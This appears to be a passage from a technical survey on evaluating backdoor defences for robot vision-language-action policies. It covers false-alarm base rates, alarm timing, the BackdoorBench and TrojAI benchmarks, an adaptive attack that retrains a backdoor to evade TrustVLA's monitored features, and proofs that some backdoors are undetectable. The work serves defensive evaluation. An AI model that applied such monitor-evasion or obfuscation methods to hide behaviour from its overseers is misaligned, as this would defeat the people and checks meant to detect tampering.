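Even a much lower false-alarm rate can overwhelm a user if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of rollouts that contain a trigger, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

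pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

On GoBA with unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected 83.4% of triggered rollouts and falsely flagged 8.57% of clean ones. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a trigger. In a million rollouts, TMT would flag about 83 of the 100 triggered ones and about 85,700 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. On a robot that performs 200 rollouts a day, it would raise about 17 false alarms daily, while a trigger would appear about once every 50 days, so the operator would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

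At this detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000 for half of the alarms to be real. That figure depends heavily on how often attacks are assumed to occur. If an attacker leaves the trigger object on the workbench all day, almost every rollout that day contains it, and a cluster of alarms is much stronger evidence than a single one.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts in its tests of BadVLA. If the true rate is F, the probability of seeing none in n independent rollouts is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

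F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 2,000, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.15%. If one rollout in 10,000 contained a trigger, a defence with that false-alarm rate and TrustVLA's detection rate of 99.5% would be right in only one alarm out of 16. The real-robot test of TMT had no false alarms in 60 clean rollouts, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 4.9%.

These limits assume independent rollouts, but false alarms can cluster by task, as Deep SVDD's appeared to. TrustVLA's 2,000 clean rollouts consisted of 50 rollouts on each of 40 tasks. If a detector tends to flag either every rollout of a task or none, the effective sample size is 40, and the upper limit on the share of similar tasks that would cause false alarms is about 7%. An evaluator would therefore learn more from testing new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

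### Delay to the first alarm

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to prevent the harm. *TMT* measures delay as the number of policy calls from the trigger's appearance to the first alarm, averaged over the rollouts that have such an alarm. This excludes missed attacks, so a detector can have a short average delay while missing nearly all attacks. On GoBA with unfamiliar tasks, TeCo had an average delay of 2.65 calls but detected only 5.7% of attacks.

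*TMT* counts an alarm at any point in a rollout as a detection, so the detection rate can include alarms raised before the trigger appeared. TrustVLA had a detection rate of 0.4% on DropVLA, but it never raised an alarm at or after the trigger's appearance, so these detections were all false alarms.

A more useful figure would be the share of triggered rollouts in which the first alarm comes after the trigger appears and before the first harmful action. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 triggered rollouts, but in 45 of those the gripper has already opened and dropped the object by the time of the alarm. The ordinary detection rate is 60%, but the detector could have prevented the drop in only 15% of rollouts. The evaluator should also allow for the time the robot needs to stop.

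### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

*BackdoorBench* shows how much a classifier defence's results depend on the choice of attack. The benchmark implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its 11,492 evaluations cover four datasets, four network designs and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. At a poisoning rate of 5% on one standard network, most defences reduced attack success without much loss of clean accuracy. Most of them easily removed the small patch from *BadNets*, but a faint picture blended over the whole image remained difficult to remove on all four datasets, so a test that uses only patches would make almost any defence look good.

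Poisoning more of the training data can make an attack easier to stop. As the poisoning rate rose, the success rate of many attacks after fine-tuning first increased and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavily poisoned networks fit the clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes them more. In one clean-label attack, the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the fine-tuning images at 5% poisoning and 92% at 10%.

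Anti-backdoor learning, a defence that isolates suspicious examples early in training, was even more sensitive to the poisoning rate. Against the same attack, all 500 examples it isolated at the 10% rate were poisoned, but at 5% none were. An evaluator who tested only the 10% rate would have missed this failure.

Some defences, especially those that prune neurons, also depend heavily on their settings. The evaluator should require developers to choose these settings without seeing triggered examples, since a real defender wouldn't have any. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods, and similarly found that effectiveness varied substantially between set-ups.

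TrojAI tested backdoor detectors on hidden models. The US standards institute NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For most rounds, they published one group of models for developing detectors and kept two others hidden. Teams submitted software to run on the first hidden group, and the organisers used the second to check whether teams had tailored their software to the first through repeated submissions.

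Reese and colleagues also tested the detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's December detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones. That team's February detectors worked better on models from the earlier rounds, so experience with more kinds of models seems to have helped.

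In the February round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. Results were similar on the two hidden groups, so the teams had apparently not tailored their detectors to the first group through repeated submissions. Moving between types of model was harder still, and a technique that worked on images often failed on language and needed considerable changes.

Four of TrojAI's rounds, with 1,912 models in total, used reinforcement-learning agents. In three of them, the agent moved through a simple grid. The fourth is closest to robotics because its observations and actions were continuous. A wheeled agent used simulated laser distance readings to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle. Other objects normally wandered at random, but when they flanked or followed the agent in a particular way, the backdoor made it head for the obstacle. These networks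 were only about one megabyte each, so success at scanning them would be weak evidence that scanning works on a VLA with billions of parameters.

The TrojAI organisers had to make their clean models accurate because detectors often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors. An evaluator of robot defences should include clean but mediocre policies to check for this mistake. The evaluator should also hold out entire tasks and types of attack, because new rollouts of a familiar task don't test how a detector performs on a new task.

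### An attacker who knows the defence

Strong results against existing attacks don't show how a defence would fare against an attack designed to defeat it, as the adaptive attacks on activation clustering demonstrated. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of this on TrustVLA. They retrained BadVLA's backdoor with a penalty for disturbing the internal features that TrustVLA monitors. They tried two penalty strengths, with 50 triggered rollouts for each. TrustVLA flagged all 100 triggered rollouts and none of the 100 clean ones. The remaining attack success rate was 6.3% with the weaker penalty and zero with the stronger one.

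This is encouraging, but the attacker evidently failed to hide the features, since TrustVLA's score still exceeded its threshold every time, and a more determined attacker might succeed. Fu and colleagues don't claim that TrustVLA withstands adaptive attackers in general. They say that a backdoor that keeps the monitored signals normal and still makes the robot fail under the trigger would disprove their account of how TrustVLA works.

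An evaluator should therefore ask how hard the adaptive attacker tried. In a convincing test, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and several attempts, and the evaluator reports whether the signal the defence monitors moved towards normal. The evaluator should also measure any remaining harm. In gaze estimation, the strongest adaptive attack on SecureGaze missed its exact target but still made the network's estimates badly wrong.

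### What a passed test can prove

Passing every available test would not prove that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient test. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

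One of their results concerns a defender who can only run the model. If the attacker controls the training and secure digital signatures exist, which nobody can forge without the secret key, the attacker can supply a model for which no efficient test finds even one input where it differs from the honest version. Only someone with the key can produce an input that activates the backdoor. The result applies to any classifier, but a defender who can read the weights might still notice signs of tampering.

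Another result covers a defender who has both the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple methods that fix part of the network at random and train the rest. The attacker chooses the supposedly random part dishonestly, and telling it apart from an honest choice would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover VLAs trained in the usual way.

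Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues state their results for classifiers, but the signature argument also applies if the hidden response is an action chunk rather than a label. The trigger is a bigger obstacle on a robot, because a camera image would have to carry a signature exactly, despite noise and changing light.

These results concern finding a backdoor before an attack. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead studies whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. In the paper's model, the attacker receives one randomly chosen input as the trigger and must change an honest function's output on it. The altered function may differ from the honest one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

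A simplified version of their argument shows why defence can work. The defender runs the suspect function on n random inputs, trains a copy on the results, and compares the two on the suspicious input. If nε is much smaller than 1, the n inputs probably include none that the attacker altered, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. If the copy is also accurate on most inputs, it will probably give the same answer as the unaltered function on a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender can detect the attack because the copy and the suspect function disagree.

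The number of inputs needed for an accurate copy depends on how flexible the functions are. A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way using two labels. With unlimited computing power, defence is possible essentially when ε is well below one divided by the VC dimension. For a network with seven billion parameters, the VC dimension could be in the billions. The guarantee would then cover only backdoors that alter fewer than about one input in several billion.

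Limited computing power makes the defender's task harder. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. But they prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can tell from its code how it works. It isn't clear which case a trained VLA more closely resembles.

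These theorems depend on labels, unlike the signature argument, because they cover only functions with two possible outputs. For continuous actions, the defender would need a tolerance for deciding when two actions differ, and a different measure of flexibility. Training a copy and comparing its actions could still carry over. The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is harder to satisfy, because an attacker who uses a red mug has chosen it deliberately, and the robot sees the mug from a different angle at almost every step.
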